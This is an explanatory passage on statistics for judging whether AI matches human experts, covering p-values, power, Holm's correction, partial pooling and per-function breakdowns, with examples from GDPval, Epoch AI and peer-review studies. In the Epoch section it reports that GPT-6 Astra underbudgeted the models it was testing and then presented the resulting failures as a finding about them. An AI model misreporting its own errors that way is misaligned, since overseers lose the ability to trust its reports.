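Suppose hiring accounts for 200 decisions and 40 disputes, and the AI wins 24 of the disputes. Forty fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time (p ≈ 0.27). The AI would need 27 wins to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result doesn't show that the AI and humans are equally good either, because the 95% interval for the AI's 4-point lead runs from about 2 points behind to 10 ahead.

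If the AI would win 60% of such disputes in the long run, the hospital would need about 190 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage. At the original log's rate of 18 disputes per 100 decisions, collecting that many would take more than 1,000 hiring decisions.

A large overall sample can't make up for a missing breakdown by function. If the AI and the expert make independent errors in the log of routine and critical decisions, the AI wins about 60 routine disputes to the expert's 33 (p = 0.007), and the expert wins about 34 critical disputes to the AI's 9 (p = 0.0002). Combined, the totals are 69 to 67 (p = 0.93), so the overall test detects neither difference.

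Published breakdowns often have too few questions in each category to support conclusions about it. In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), one model failed 9 of 12 questions on evidence and policy (75%). The 95% interval runs from 47% to 91%, which includes the model's failure rates on questions from patients (63%) and clinicians (58%). The 1,499 forecasting questions that Bosse and colleagues generated fall into 12 topics, the largest with 337 questions and the smallest two with 29 each. Even the largest topic has barely enough questions to separate the scores of 70% and 60% forecasts by two standard errors when the true chance is 70%.

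Testing many functions also raises the chance of a false positive. If a hospital tests 12 functions in which the AI and the experts are equally good, it has about a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5%. The hospital orders the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below 0.05/12, the second below 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. For a function with 40 disputes to pass the strictest threshold, one side has to win at least 30. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, used this correction when comparing 12 algorithms that predict hospital patients' outcomes.

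*Partial pooling* makes better use of small functions. Instead of taking each function's result at face value or replacing it with the overall average, the hospital moves it part of the way towards the average. The function's own result gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

where *s* is the standard error of that result and τ is how much the true leads typically vary between functions. Suppose the average lead is zero and τ is 4 points. If the AI leads by 3 points in triage with a standard error of 1, the weight is 0.94 and the estimate stays at 2.8. If it leads by 12 points in hiring with a standard error of 8, the weight is only 0.2 and the estimate falls to 2.4. What looked like the AI's best function may just have been its noisiest.

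Pooling can also hide a danger. The AI's 25-point deficit on critical decisions has a standard error of about 6 points, so the same calculation would shrink it to under 8 points. But that calculation treats critical decisions as just another function picked at random, when the hospital singled them out because they might be different. The hospital should pool only functions that it has no prior reason to treat differently, and publish the unpooled results as well. With only two or three functions, it can't estimate τ well enough to rely on pooling.

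### Did real breakdowns change the conclusion?

Salinas and colleagues compared contract-law professors with two Google systems, Gemini and NotebookLM, on four types of question, from recalling what a case held to applying the law to invented facts. Judges preferred Gemini's answers to the professors' in 74% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the type, and NotebookLM's in 73% to 77%. The results varied so little by type that the overall figure of about 75% was a fair summary.

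Breaking down the quality of peer reviews gave a more mixed picture. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists assessed each criticism separately for whether it was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. These are criteria rather than functions, but an average can hide differences between them in the same way:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Top-rated human reviewer |
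|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.2% | 92.3% |
| Significance of correct criticisms, from 0 to 2 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Well supported, among those that were correct and mattered | 97.1% | 92.2% |
| Met the highest standard on all three | 60.0% | 48.2% |

GPT-5.2 did better on the combined measure (p = 0.009) but was wrong almost twice as often. An author who can quickly dismiss a mistaken criticism might prefer its reviews, while an editor who might reject a paper because of one should care more about the first row. First Proof marks correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which is useful for the same reason. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

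Results also vary by occupation. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals compare AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations, without telling them which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original results, matched or beat the human on 47.6% of deliverables, which suggested near-parity. But in some sectors every model had a low win rate, while in others, including government and retail, the strongest models came close to parity. Newer models have since raised the best overall figure to roughly 74%.

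The original results varied even more by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* gives Claude's win rate as 14% on plain text and 45% to 50% on spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and other formats. The formats involved different occupations and tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that Claude was bad at writing. Claude was particularly good at layout, which may have helped it wherever layout counted. A publisher who relied on the overall 47.6% could have badly overestimated the model.

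The results for single occupations are much weaker evidence. The professionals graded only five tasks per occupation, and even winning all five would give a p-value of only 0.06. Patwardhan and colleagues had three graders judge each of three attempts at every task, which makes the verdict on that task more reliable but doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks.

Overall scores were also close on a Thai bar exam in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), where eight models averaged 13.12 points out of 30 and 42 students averaged 12.04. The models matched or beat the students on two questions that rewarded fairly mechanical use of legal rules. They had the most trouble with a question that required distinguishing how partners manage a business between themselves from what they owe outsiders. This suggests where the models were weak, but the evidence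 comes from a single question, and the humans were students, not experts.

The breakdown matters most when an organisation is deciding which work to hand over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work that Epoch AI staff do regularly. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements across five categories, where 100% would mean the institute could automate the task. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

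Staff would have rejected or revised every output, so the average doesn't mean that Epoch could automate 65% of the work. But Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them also keeps the average down, so the score can stay the same while AI takes over more of the work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's overall capability index, met the employee standard.

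Breakdowns can also change which AI looks best. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra beat Fable 5.1 on that index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), five systems each came first in at least one of 13 categories.

### What each line of a report should contain

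A hospital could publish one line for each function, with eight entries. This invented example is for triage, with the entries set out vertically:

| Entry | Triage |
|---|---|
| Function | Deciding whether a patient who writes in needs to be seen the same day |
| Cases | 600, the same for the AI and the expert |
| Disputes | 96 |
| Type of resolver | Later events for 30, a blinded panel for 54 |
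| Share unresolved | 12 of the 96 disputes (12.5%) |
| Experts' exposure | Sealed answers, but five months of daily work with the AI beforehand |
| Difference in accuracy | AI 2.7 points behind (95% interval: 5.7 behind to 0.3 ahead) |
| Cost of errors | In the resolved disputes, the AI told 9 urgent patients to wait and the expert told 3; the AI called in 41 patients needlessly and the expert 31 |

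The AI won 34 of the 84 resolved disputes and the expert won 50, which gives the gap of 16 cases in 600, or 2.7 points. Depending on how the 12 unresolved disputes were settled, the gap could be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.7 points. The interval allows only for chance, so a reader has to consider this range as well. The interval extends well beyond the hospital's equivalence margin of two points, so the hospital can't claim convergence in accuracy for triage. The hospital also can't be confident that the expert is better.

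The last entry may matter more than the difference in accuracy. If sending away an urgent patient is 20 times as bad as a needless visit, the AI's mistakes in these disputes are as bad as 221 needless visits and the expert's are as bad as 91. That difference arises mostly because the AI missed nine urgent patients and the expert missed three. This could easily be luck (p = 0.15), but the hospital now knows which mistakes to look for in the next 600 cases.

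Few published comparisons rate the severity of both the AI's and the humans' mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing answers were, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. Most of the others were much milder, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Without the same ratings for the losing human work, we can't tell whether GPT-5's worst mistakes were more common than people's.

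### The case for a single score

The strongest evidence for a single score is that it often identifies the better system. When Pollet and McDermott compared prediction algorithms on tasks that clinicians would care about, the algorithm that was better overall did worse in only 15.2% of comparisons on one hospital dataset and 16.7% on the other. *ProfBench* (2025), which tests AI on professional work in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, gives each field the same number of tasks and argues that its overall score reflects ability in all four.

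That is a good reason to use an overall score when choosing which AI to try first, but a weaker one when deciding whether an AI can replace experts. The same model could rank first among AIs in both finance and physics while beating the experts in one field and losing to them in the other.

Decision-makers also want one number because they often face one decision. A hospital that must buy a system for every department or none has to combine the results. It should weight them by how often each kind of case occurs and how much harm each mistake does, and publish the weights. Plain accuracy is weighted too, since it counts every mistake as equally bad and the logged mix of cases as the right one. If the hospital can adopt the AI one department at a time, it doesn't need a total.

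More seriously, an evaluator can define the functions to favor one side. Someone who splits triage by age, symptom and time of day will eventually find a group in which the AI leads. Merging categories works too, because combining critical decisions with many routine ones hides the results on the critical ones. Even an honest choice of categories is open to dispute. GDPval chose its occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call selection by share of GDP a mistake for tracking frontier models, and test fields such as chip design and cybersecurity instead. They deliberately leave out government, one of the sectors where GDPval found AI closest to parity.

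The hospital can limit this freedom by listing its functions before anyone sees the results, then publishing the result for every function along with the total. It should separate two kinds of work if it could hand one to the AI and keep the other, or if mistakes in one are much more harmful. Categories that already exist for other reasons, such as departments or job descriptions, are harder to tailor to a result.

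Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, wants evaluations designed for the many ways people use AI. She compares them to drug trials, which test a treatment for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. Doctronic's proposal shows why this matters, because it used results from diagnosing new complaints to support renewing prescriptions. But if evaluations were divided too finely, each use would have too few cases to draw conclusions from.

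Small samples are therefore the best objection to a detailed breakdown, and they should limit how many functions the hospital reports. They don't justify reporting only the total, which can be a precise average without being informative about the decision at hand. The hospital can also test a different mix of decisions from the one in its log. If it tests 500 routine and 500 critical decisions instead of 900 and 100, it gets five times as many critical cases and can still calculate the total for its usual mix.
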